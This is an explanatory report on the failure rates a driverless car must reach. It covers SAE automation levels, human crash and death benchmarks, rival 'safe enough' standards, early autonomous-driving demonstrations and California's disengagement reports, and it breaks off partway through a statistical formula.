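# Rare driving situations and the reliability a driverless car needs

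## What driverless operation asks of a car, and what makes a situation rare

A driverless car drives with no person on board, or remotely at the controls, who is ready to take over at once. Any passengers take no part in the driving. In the 1990s, research cars steered themselves for most of a long highway trip. Paid rides with nobody at the wheel came decades later, and companies still offer them only in certain places and conditions. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports more than 270 million miles of driverless operation through the end of June 2026. Much of the work since those early demonstrations has dealt with rare situations and the very low failure rate a car must reach before people can sensibly let it handle them without a human driver.

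### Nobody left to correct a mistake

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels by how the work is divided between the person and the system. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road and corrects the system. At Level 3 the system does all the driving and the person may look away, but has to take over on request, usually with several seconds' notice. A Level 4 system must also cope with its own breakdowns and bring the car to a safe stop without help, though only within limited conditions. A Level 5 system can do all this wherever and whenever an ordinary driver could drive.

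What changes at Level 4 is what happens after an error. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and an attentive driver catches 999 out of every 1,000 of them. Together they let one mistake through per million miles. Take the driver away and the car lets one through every 1,000 miles, so the software has to become a thousand times more reliable merely to leave the car as safe as it was. (The numbers are invented; the multiplication is the point.)

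According to SAE International, manufacturers assign the level based on what they intend the product to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. The level therefore doesn't show how well a car drives. A prototype that its maker intends to be Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a person sits in the driver's seat to catch its errors. The level also doesn't show how hard the driving is, since airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades.

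An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving within stated limits. These operating limits, which the industry calls the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which the developer designed the system to drive. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A safety driver is a trained person in the car who watches the system during testing and takes over when needed. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for test cars, requires that person to sit in the driver's seat and be able to take over immediately.

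A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a system should reach when it cannot continue, such as being parked on the shoulder or stopped in the lane. In remote assistance, staff elsewhere help the car by answering queries from its software or suggesting a path, while the software does the driving. A remote worker might look through the cameras at a large object in the lane, recognise an empty bag, and tell the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes. SAE International's definition of driverless operation includes an empty car with a remote person on standby to drive it. The stricter sense excludes that arrangement because the person on standby could still correct a mistake.

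### From sensors to steering

For most of the field's history, engineers built automated driving systems as a chain of separate modules, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data, and a localisation step works out where the car is, often using a detailed map. Perception finds and classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

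When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the perception module outputs a box labeled "pedestrian", a distance and a walking speed. The prediction module calculates that the pedestrian will be in the car's lane in two seconds. The planning module selects a lower speed, and the control module applies the brakes. If the car fails to slow, engineers can inspect each module's output to find the one that went wrong.

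The weakness of a modular system lies in what its modules pass to each other. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that a box and a label leave out most of the scene, and the planner may need some of the missing information. Errors also pass from one module to the next. If perception misreads a red light as green, the planner computes a path that would be correct for a green light, and the car drives into cross traffic. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the newer designs, adds that a perception module can score well on detection tests that have little to do with how well the car plans.

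End-to-end learning is the main alternative. In its purest form one neural network takes in sensor data and puts out steering and acceleration, and the training process adjusts the whole network at once to reduce errors in the final driving. The idea is old. Kapse traces it to ALVINN, a 1989 system that steered from a coarse camera image and a laser range finder through a network with 29 hidden units. What changed in the 2020s, on Nebot and Berrio Perez's account, was scale: developers could now train on millions of hours of driving from large fleets. They date Tesla's switch to 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. (That product still requires a driver to supervise it.)

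A single network is hard to inspect. If the car runs a red light, there may be no intermediate output to show whether the network failed to detect the light or detected it and kept driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for rejecting a pure end-to-end design, although Waymo has also replaced the old collection of small modules with a few large models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the resulting system. A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data and identifies objects. A slower component, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets the scene. If a vehicle is burning beside a technically clear lane, this model can signal that the car should go another way. A third component combines the two outputs and proposes a path, which a separate validation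 layer checks before the car follows it.

How far this differs from Tesla's approach is disputed. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who says that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that developers can train a system end to end and still keep modules inside it. That seems right, so the label is a poor guide to a system's design. How much of the driving the system learns matters more. Engineers can read a rule they wrote to work out what it does at a flooded street, but when a model has learned the behaviour, what it does there depends heavily on its training data.

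### Writing a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind per mile of driving. The failure may be a death, an injury, a crash, or an intervention by the safety driver, and a rate is close to meaningless if the kind isn't stated. Because serious failures are rare, statisticians usually quote them per million or per 100 million miles, while reliability engineers often prefer failures per hour.

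The best-known figure for human driving in the United States is the death rate. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. Converting that rate to deaths per hour requires an average speed. Drivers in the AAA Foundation's *American Driving Survey* covered 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes a day in 2024, an average of 30.9 mph.

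| Way of writing it | US road deaths, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Per 100 million miles | 1.10 |
| Per million miles | 0.011 |
| Per mile | 0.000000011 (1.1 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Miles per death | about 91 million |
| Per hour of driving | 0.00000034 (3.4 × 10⁻⁷) |
| Hours of driving per death | about 2.9 million |

At the survey's average of 31.1 miles a day, one driver would need about 8,000 years to cover 91 million miles.

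The hourly figures need some care because they depend on speed. A robotaxi that averages 15 mph in city traffic, with the same death rate per mile, would have about half as many deaths per hour, but a trip across town would be no safer.

Percentages cause worse trouble when the unit is missing. Russell Ong, who leads product management at the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew that executives would be comfortable if the required reliability were 99.9%, but that carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. If the unit is miles, 99.997% allows a failure about every 33,000 miles. If it is trips, it allows one about every 425,000 miles, at the AAA Foundation's average of 2.44 trips a day. If a failure means a death, both rates are far worse than human driving, since Americans complete roughly 99.9999989% of their miles without one.

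These conversions have started to matter in law. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Testing whether a system meets that standard with crash statistics requires counting the same kind of failure, in the same unit, for the system and for human drivers.

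### Rare to people and rare in the data

People in the industry call an awkward situation an "edge case", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, described edge cases to Tech Brew as odd examples that are unlikely to come up in regular driving. An edge case in this sense is something that would surprise a person, such as somebody walking down the street with a disco ball, an example from Ed Olson of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility.

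In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman (2026) more usefully defines an edge case as something that the training data under-represents or omits, whether or not people find it unusual. Koopman's team once examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction zones. Yellow raincoats are common on wet days, but they were an edge case for that system, and a dangerous one because it could fail to detect the people wearing them.

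Situations that are rare for human drivers can also be common in a system's training data. Few drivers ever see a burning car, but a developer can add thousands of simulated ones to the training data, and if the simulations are realistic enough, the system may handle a real one without difficulty. A human driver's surprise is a poor guide to what will be hard for the system, partly because people can reason about things they have never seen. Olson gives the example of a 16-year-old just out of driving lessons, who copes despite having seen very little.

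An edge case can also consist entirely of familiar things. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The training data may include many signs, poles and pedestrians but very few examples of this combination.

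Koopman goes further, arguing that any mistake by the system, equipment faults aside, shows that it has met an edge case. That is probably too strong. A programming error can make the system mishandle a situation that is common in its training data, and calling every mistake an edge case doesn't help explain why it happened. An edge case is better defined as a situation the system handles badly because its training data contained too few examples of it. School buses may then qualify, even though Tech Brew considers them too common to count.

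Developers can and do collect missing examples of any one situation. The difficulty is the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose there are 10,000 such kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles. An average driver, who covers about 11,350 miles a year, would wait nearly 900 years for any particular one, and a test fleet that had driven a million miles would probably have no example of it. Yet the same driver would meet one of the 10,000 every 1,000 miles on average, or about once a month. If a team found 100 of them and fixed how the car handles each one, the average distance between the remaining situations would rise only from 1,000 miles to 1,010.

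Real situations, unlike these, vary in frequency, and how much a developer gains from more driving depends on how quickly frequency falls from the common situations to the rare ones. How often a developer encounters a rare situation also depends on the size of its fleet. The average driver would take 88 years to encounter something that happens once in a million miles, while Waymo, whose cars cover millions of miles a week, describes one-in-a-million events as a weekly occurrence.

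## Setting the failure rate a driverless car must meet

No developer can find every rare situation and prepare a driverless car for it, so the car will sometimes fail, and someone has to decide what failure rate is tolerable. The usual starting point is how often human drivers fail.

### Human crash, injury and death rates

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 US figures of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The newest complete official figures are for 2024, when there were 1.19 deaths and 74 injured people per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The overview also reports 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.294 trillion miles, which works out at 188 per 100 million miles.

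| Event | Per 100 million miles | Miles between events | Hours between events | Reliability per mile | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, 2013 | 1.09 | 92 million | 3.0 million | 99.9999989% | 7 |
| Death, 2024 | 1.19 | 84 million | 2.7 million | 99.9999988% | 7 |
| Reported injury, 2013 | 77 | 1.30 million | 42,000 | 99.999923% | 6 |
| Reported injury, 2024 | 74 | 1.35 million | 44,000 | 99.999926% | 6 |
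| Reported crash, 2013 | 190 | 526,000 | 17,000 | 99.99981% | 5 |
| Reported crash, 2024 | 188 | 533,000 | 17,200 | 99.99981% | 5 |

The hours again assume an average speed of 30.9 mph, and reliability is the share of miles without the event. Engineers often count the nines at the start of this number. Each extra nine means a tenfold cut in failures, so the count is a coarse measure. The US death rate could rise eightfold from its 2024 level, and reliability would still be seven nines.

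A target based on human drivers also needs to specify a year, because their death rate changes. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), deaths per 100 million vehicle miles rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to about 1.10 in 2025. A driverless car with a constant rate of 1.24 would have been 10 percent safer than the average driver in 2021 and 13 percent more dangerous in 2025.

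NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a still lower rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for January to June 2026. The rate is usually higher in the second half of the year, so the fair comparison is with the 1.05 of early 2025.

### Adjusting the benchmark

The national average mixes interstates, farm roads and city streets. NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the 2024 death rate at 1.56 per 100 million miles on rural roads and 1.01 on urban ones. Rates vary even more between types of urban road. The federal table *Fatality Rate per 100 Million Annual VMT* (2015) puts Arizona's 2014 rate at 0.60 on urban interstates and 2.86 on the main urban roads below freeway standard. A company therefore needs a much stricter target if its cars keep to freeways than if they keep to city streets.

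Death rates also differ widely between states, though figures for short periods are noisy. NHTSA estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, Massachusetts had 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles and Mississippi had 1.60. Mississippi's rate a year earlier was 1.25.

The benchmark also depends on which vehicles are counted. Kalra and Paddock point out that motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, and that leaving them out would lower the benchmark. Motorcyclists made up 6,228 of the 39,254 deaths in 2024. Without them, the rate falls from 1.19 to about 1.00, ignoring the small share of miles that motorcycles cover.

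Local figures are better for a service in a particular city. Waymo publishes benchmarks for human drivers in the places where it operates. These benchmarks are based on state crash records and estimates of miles driven, and they cover passenger vehicles but exclude freeways.

| Human benchmark, crashed vehicles per million miles | Phoenix | Los Angeles | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
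| Any reported injury | 1.95 | 2.49 | 6.71 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.93 |

A car with 0.20 serious-injury crashes per million miles would have twice the human benchmark rate in Phoenix but only about half the benchmark rate in San Francisco. San Francisco's benchmark is nearly four times Phoenix's for serious injuries but only about one and a half times for airbag deployments. One likely reason is that a car can badly hurt a pedestrian or cyclist without setting off an airbag.

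Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive within each city. In an invented example, human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and they do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so their average is three. If a robotaxi company does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same mix of miles would average five. Comparing the robotaxis with the average of three would make them look worse than they are. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the adjustment does not cover the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

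Police counts leave out crashes that nobody reports. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true 2013 rates were 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 77 and 190 reported. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit organisation, estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, or about 398 per 100 million miles, roughly double the police count.

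Robotaxi companies must report even minor contact that causes damage, so comparing all their crashes with police records would be unfair to them. Waymo focuses on more serious outcomes. For injury crashes, it assumes that 32 percent of human crashes go unreported and divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47 percent and makes the car's target easier to meet. This correction is reasonable but uncertain, because the 32 percent is a national estimate and reporting probably differs between cities. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

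The last adjustment is to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in a crash after 100 miles. A company records the miles of its own cars and the crashes those cars are in, so its figures resemble the second of these rates. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the 1.9 figure would hold it to a standard about 1.8 times too strict.

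Death rates can be mismatched in the same way. The 39,254 deaths in 2024 occurred in 36,297 fatal crashes, which involved 55,620 drivers. Per 100 million miles, there were 1.19 deaths, 1.10 fatal crashes and 1.69 drivers in fatal crashes. People could loosely call any of these the human death rate. If a company reports how often its cars are in fatal crashes, the matching benchmark is 1.69.

### Rival standards of "safe enough"

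Comparing a driverless car with the average driver shows whether replacing today's traffic with such cars would reduce harm. The average includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, and many people think a machine should do better than that. The global rules of June 2026, for instance, refer to a competent human driver.

A sober, attentive driver is a more demanding standard, but the death rate for such drivers is hard to estimate. Crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30 percent of US traffic deaths in 2024. Removing those deaths but keeping all the miles gives 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles. The true rate for sober driving would be somewhat higher, because drunk drivers drove an unknown number of those miles. NHTSA also attributes 8.2 percent of deaths to crashes with a distracted driver and 1.6 percent to crashes with a drowsy one. Even if none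 of these overlapped with the alcohol cases, removing them too would only lower the rate to 0.71.

Waymo works around the missing mileage data by applying this standard to individual situations. It compares how well its system avoids collisions with how well a reference driver would, defined as "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). This comparison works well for a car cutting in or a child running into the road, but it doesn't show how often a careful driver would have avoided the situation altogether, perhaps by slowing down much earlier.

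Vehicle age complicates any comparison with human drivers. In 2024, 62 percent of the people who died in cars, SUVs, pickups and vans were in vehicles at least ten years old. A new robotaxi has better brakes and airbags than many of these vehicles, which may explain part of its advantage over the average driver. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have therefore also compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving the latest vehicles.

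Another approach is to require a fixed margin, such as 10, 75 or 90 percent fewer deaths than the human average. Based on the 2024 average, the limits would be 1.07, 0.30 and 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles. A wide margin leaves room for errors in the benchmark, but a 10 percent margin leaves very little, because excluding motorcyclists alone changes the benchmark by about 16 percent.

If driverless cars had to have 75 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same city, they would be allowed one every 40 million miles in Phoenix and one every 10 million in San Francisco. A company could defend these as the same standard because the percentage reduction is the same. It could also adopt the Phoenix figure everywhere, on the view that people in San Francisco deserve equally safe cars, but that might delay the service in San Francisco, where human driving does the most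 harm.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set a far stricter engineering target in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They put human driving at about one death per million hours and argued that society would accept driverless cars only if they were a thousand times safer. Their target was therefore one death per billion hours, or about 0.003 per 100 million miles at 30.9 mph. If all US traffic met this target, about 107 people would die on the roads each year.

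The factor of a thousand is an assumption about public acceptance and does not follow from first principles. The Mobileye researchers did derive a mathematical model from first principles, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which sets minimum rules that every driverless car should satisfy. One rule is to keep enough distance to stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard. A car that follows the rules should never cause a crash if it perceives its surroundings correctly, but a tolerable rate still has to be set for perception errors. Other drivers can also run into a car that follows every rule, and the human benchmarks count crashes regardless of who was to blame.

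Automotive safety standards use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" without attaching a number to it. Waymo uses the phrase in its safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company says its crash statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It decides that beforehand, using approval guidelines for each software release.

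The advantage of this standard is that a good average cannot excuse a known defect. If a car is far safer than human drivers overall but regularly fails to stop for school buses, and a software change would fix it, most people would call the remaining risk unreasonable. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and at first that is usually the company that wants to launch the car. A numerical target makes it easier for outsiders to object. Using both seems better than using either alone.

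### The argument for deploying early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case for a modest target in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), also for RAND. They compared allowing driverless cars that were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, and hundreds of thousands more in some.

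A simple calculation shows how such a small initial advantage can matter so much. Suppose that driverless cars, once allowed, take over another 2 percent of US miles each year, and that they become 90 percent safer than human drivers in year 15, whether they are allowed now or only then. About 39,000 people die on US roads each year. If allowed now, at 10 percent safer than human drivers, the cars would save only about 80 lives in the first year. By year 20 they would be driving 40 percent of all miles and saving about 14,000 lives a year. If they were not allowed until year 15, they would be driving 10 percent of miles in year 20 and saving about 3,500 lives a year.

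So nearly all the benefit comes from the head start in replacing human drivers. The benefit would be larger if cars improved faster with more experience on the road. The worry about public trust is strongest here, because the argument depends on the fleet continuing to grow. People may be much less forgiving of a machine than of a human driver, and one shocking crash can stop a programme that is doing well on average. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year. If early crashes led to a 15-year halt, the head start in the example would disappear.

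A separate objection is that driverless cars would kill some people who would have lived if humans had kept driving, even if total deaths fell. With a 10 percent improvement, 90 people die instead of 100, but they need not be 90 of the same people. The families of the additional victims can point to the company responsible, while the people who are saved never find out. Kalra and Groves's case rests on total deaths, so a saved life counts the same whether or not anyone can identify the person. People who think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will want a larger improvement over human drivers.

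Risk can also shift from one group to another. Pedestrians accounted for 7,080 of the 39,254 deaths in 2024. If driverless cars halved all other deaths but increased pedestrian deaths by half, the total would fall by about 32 percent, but 3,540 more pedestrians would die each year. Those pedestrians would bear the extra risk without having chosen to ride. Careful drivers could also be worse off. A sober driver who switched to a car 10 percent safer than average might make the roads more dangerous, because that car's death rate is 1.07, well above the rough figure of 0.83 for sober driving.

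These objections support adding conditions to the target more than waiting for near perfection. A regulator could allow a small fleet at a modest margin, require that no group of road users becomes worse off, and require a larger margin as the fleet grows. Checking that no group becomes worse off requires a separate benchmark for each group. Based on Waymo's figures, human drivers in the areas where it operates would have about 34 injury crashes with pedestrians per 100 million miles, 24 with cyclists and 16 with motorcyclists.

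The 10 percent question is largely settled for Waymo, because its reported injury rates are far below the local benchmarks. It remains open for newer companies, and for deaths, which are so rare that a company must drive hundreds of millions of miles to show even human-level performance. The table below gives each standard as a death rate, using 2024 as the base year.

| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles per death |
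|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 1.19 | 84 million |
| 10 percent safer than average | 1.07 | 93 million |
| Average on urban roads | 1.01 | 99 million |
| Sober driver (rough estimate) | 0.83 | 120 million |
| 75 percent safer than average | 0.30 | 336 million |
| 90 percent safer than average | 0.12 | 840 million |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target | 0.003 | 31 billion |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No fixed number | No fixed number |

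## Judging a prototype from its demonstrations

Once a developer has chosen a target failure rate, it has to find out how far its prototype is from that target. The first public evidence is usually a demonstration, such as a long trip or a smooth ride for a guest. Demonstrations have been impressive since 1995, but they provide little information about the failure rate.

### Three decades of long drives

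In July 1995, Carnegie Mellon University researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in a Pontiac minivan that steered itself. Their program, RALPH, used a video camera to find the middle of the lane. According to Automotive IQ's *Top Five*, it steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, or 98.2 percent.

That score covers only steering. The researchers worked the throttle and brake, as Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* notes, so RALPH would count as a Level 1 system today. Jochem's memoir of the trip in Jalopnik, *They Drove Cross-Country In An Autonomous Minivan Without GPS. In 1995*, describes a route planned around two interstates and puts the cost of the vehicle and software at under $20,000. The researchers had to take the wheel in ordinary conditions, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma,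 No Hands* (2015) lists as new paving without lane markings, low sun and shadows.

That November a group at the Bundeswehr University Munich, led by Ernst Dickmanns, sent a Mercedes sedan from Munich to Odense in Denmark, with computers controlling its speed as well as its steering. Dickmanns (2021), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, reports more than 1,600 km (about 1,000 miles) of automated driving and says the car handled about 95 percent of the distance tried without human support. The longest unbroken stretch was about 160 km, according to the project's web page *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995* (Dyna-Vision). The car reached 180 km/h, a speed at which the safety driver had to spot distant obstacles. It changed lanes more than 400 times, but the safety driver started each change, and the car had no rear view on this trip.

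The car's software repeatedly failed at construction sites. German road crews mark temporary lanes with yellow lines that override the white ones, and the two colours looked the same in the car's black-and-white camera images. The software would quit, and quit again after a reset, so a person had to drive until the roadworks ended.

In June 1998 an Italian car called ARGO spent six days touring Italy, mainly on motorways. A flyer from the ARGO project advertised about 94 percent automatic driving, but also gave the automatic distance as about 1,950 km out of 2,000, which would be 97.5 percent. The project's *Statistical analysis of the tour* lists seven legs totalling 1,860 km, with automatic-driving percentages from 85.1 to 95.4. Their average, weighted by distance, is 91 percent.

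The American defence research agency DARPA then held races for cars with no one inside. No vehicle finished the first desert race in 2004, and five finished the second in 2005. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won the third race, the 2007 Urban Challenge, which added junctions and other traffic. An empty car either completes the course or doesn't, so it cannot score 98 percent. However, the courses were closed to the public, which removed many of the situations a car would meet in a real city.

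Google's founders set a similar pass-or-fail test on public roads, with a person in the car. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) recounts that in 2009 they challenged their engineers to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, each without an intervention. The team finished the first by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010. Waymo now says that demonstration videos are fun to make but that the real challenge is scaling up to millions of safe rides.

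Durbin (2015) reported in *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* that an Audi fitted out by the supplier Delphi had driven itself 99 percent of the time, with people taking over in places such as construction zones. That was less than a percentage point above the 1995 score, although Delphi's car handled more of the driving task.

A caption in Tesla's 2016 video stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, later testified about how the company made the video. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that the car followed a route Tesla had mapped in 3D beforehand, that drivers intervened during test runs, and that a car hit a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the aim was to show what Tesla could build, and that customers' cars could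 not yet do the same. Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies* reports that Tesla needed several takes to get a run without human help.

### What "percent autonomous" leaves out

The percentage of distance a car drives itself doesn't show how often a person took over. Suppose a person drives 1.8 percent of a 2,800-mile trip, or about 50 miles. If the person drove in one-mile stretches, the car needed help every 56 miles. If each takeover lasted ten seconds at 60 mph, there were about 300 takeovers, or one every 9 miles. If the person drove a single 50-mile stretch through a snowstorm, there was only one takeover. In all three cases, the car drove itself for 98.2 percent of the distance. Human drivers, by comparison, have a reported injury about every 1.3 million miles.

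ARGO's results show the problem because they include the longest automatic stretch on each leg. Between Ferrara and Ancona the car drove 91.1 percent of 260 km, or 237 km, but never more than 15.1 km at a time, so it needed at least 16 separate stretches. Between Pavia and Ferrara it drove 86.4 percent of 340 km, with a longest stretch of 54.3 km, so six stretches could have been enough. The Ferrara–Ancona leg may well have needed more interventions despite its higher percentage. Over the whole tour there were at least 69 stretches, averaging no more than 25 km (15 miles).

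The percentage also doesn't measure how serious the interventions were. Taking the wheel for a mile to pass through a toll station lowers the percentage more than grabbing the wheel for two seconds to avoid a truck.

The choice of route can matter even more. Motorways have no pedestrian crossings and few sharp turns, so a high score there is weak evidence about city driving. In 2025 The Drive reported that an eight-year-old Prius fitted with a $1,000 driver-assistance device had driven from coast to coast 99 percent autonomously. That equals the score of Delphi's specially equipped Audi, but it doesn't mean the Prius was ready to drive without anyone in it.

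### Why an intervention is not a crash

Counting interventions is an improvement, but it does not give a crash rate. A safety driver should intervene before it is clear whether the car would have crashed, so many interventions turn out to be unnecessary.

Waymo tries to separate these cases by simulating what would have happened if the safety driver had done nothing. Harris describes the 2016 results in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo's drivers took over many thousands of times a year, but the company reported only the 124 cases in which it judged that the car would have done something unsafe. In nine of those, the simulated car hit an obstacle or another road user. The cars drove 635,868 miles, so there was one reported intervention about every 5,100 miles and one simulated collision about every 71,000.

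Those nine collisions amount to 14 per million miles, about four times the human rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million. The human figure leaves out unreported crashes, so the real gap was probably smaller. The estimate also depends on the simulation's assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted.

Some safety driver interventions look trivial but prevent what would be a crash in an empty car. In October 2021 the software in a driverless Pony.ai test car wrongly flagged a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location and shut down. The car hit a road sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). With an alert safety driver, the same shutdown might have led only to a routine disengagement.

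### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, California required every company testing on its public roads to report each year how far its cars had driven and how many disengagements they had, meaning times when the technology failed or a safety driver took over for safety. The figures below for 2016 come from Harris, those for 2020 from Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, and those for 2025 from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The reporting years for 2020 and 2025 began the previous December.

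| Year | Company | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Bosch | 0.7 |
| 2016 | Tesla | 3 |
| 2016 | Waymo | 5,128 |
| 2020 | Cruise | 28,520 |
| 2020 | Waymo | 29,945 |
| 2025 | Nuro | 646 |
| 2025 | Waymo | 19,234 |
| 2025 | Zoox | 60,682 |

This table is close to useless as a ranking of safety. Cruise almost matched Waymo in 2020 and lost its driverless permits three years later. Waymo's figure fell by more than a third between 2020 and 2025, while the company was building a large driverless service. One likely reason is that companies did not have to report disengagements under deployment permits, which cover commercial service. Waymo's most mature driving could therefore be missing from the count, leaving tests of newer software or harder conditions.

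Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things. The Robot Report notes that each company decides what counts as a disengagement. A company could report fewer disengagements by testing on easier roads or by telling safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in, though waiting longer would make the testing more dangerous.

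The miles behind a disengagement count can be unusual, as Tesla's 2016 report shows. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, nearly all of them in four cars over one long weekend in October. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog says Tesla was testing mainly to film advertisements. Tesla has hardly appeared in the reports since, and CBT News puts its total at 562 test miles since 2016. California does not require reports for systems below Level 3, which include the driver-supervised software Tesla sells.

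The disengagement reports were more useful for tracking one company over a short period. Cruise's rate fell from more than 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to fewer than three in September 2016, which is hard to explain without real improvement. Nuro's drop from 2,044 miles between disengagements in 2024 to 646 in 2025 is more ambiguous, because the company may have moved to harder tests.

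California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published its figures for 2025 in February 2026. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warned that disengagement reports were not meant for comparing companies. New rules in April 2026 ended the requirement to file them. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers.

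Companies must now report every time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, and every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive it away. For test cars on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, they must also report hard braking. The rules define this as a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (7 mph).

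A physical threshold like that is much harder to interpret selectively. The system failure category looks weaker, because it refers to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. If the software is working normally but misjudges an unfamiliar situation, a company might decide not to count the takeover, even though an outsider would want to know about that kind of edge case.

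### What a flawless ride can prove

In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in a Waymo prototype. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the car drove perfectly and that he had thought the technology was very close. A short calculation shows how little such a ride can prove.

Let R be the car's reliability per mile, meaning its chance of completing a mile without a failure. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of completing n miles without a failure is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Suppose a car with a certain R would complete the trial without a failure only 5 percent of the time. If the trial does go perfectly, R is probably higher than that, and statisticians say so with 95 percent confidence. Kalra and Paddock write the confidence as C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for the number of miles gives:

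n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

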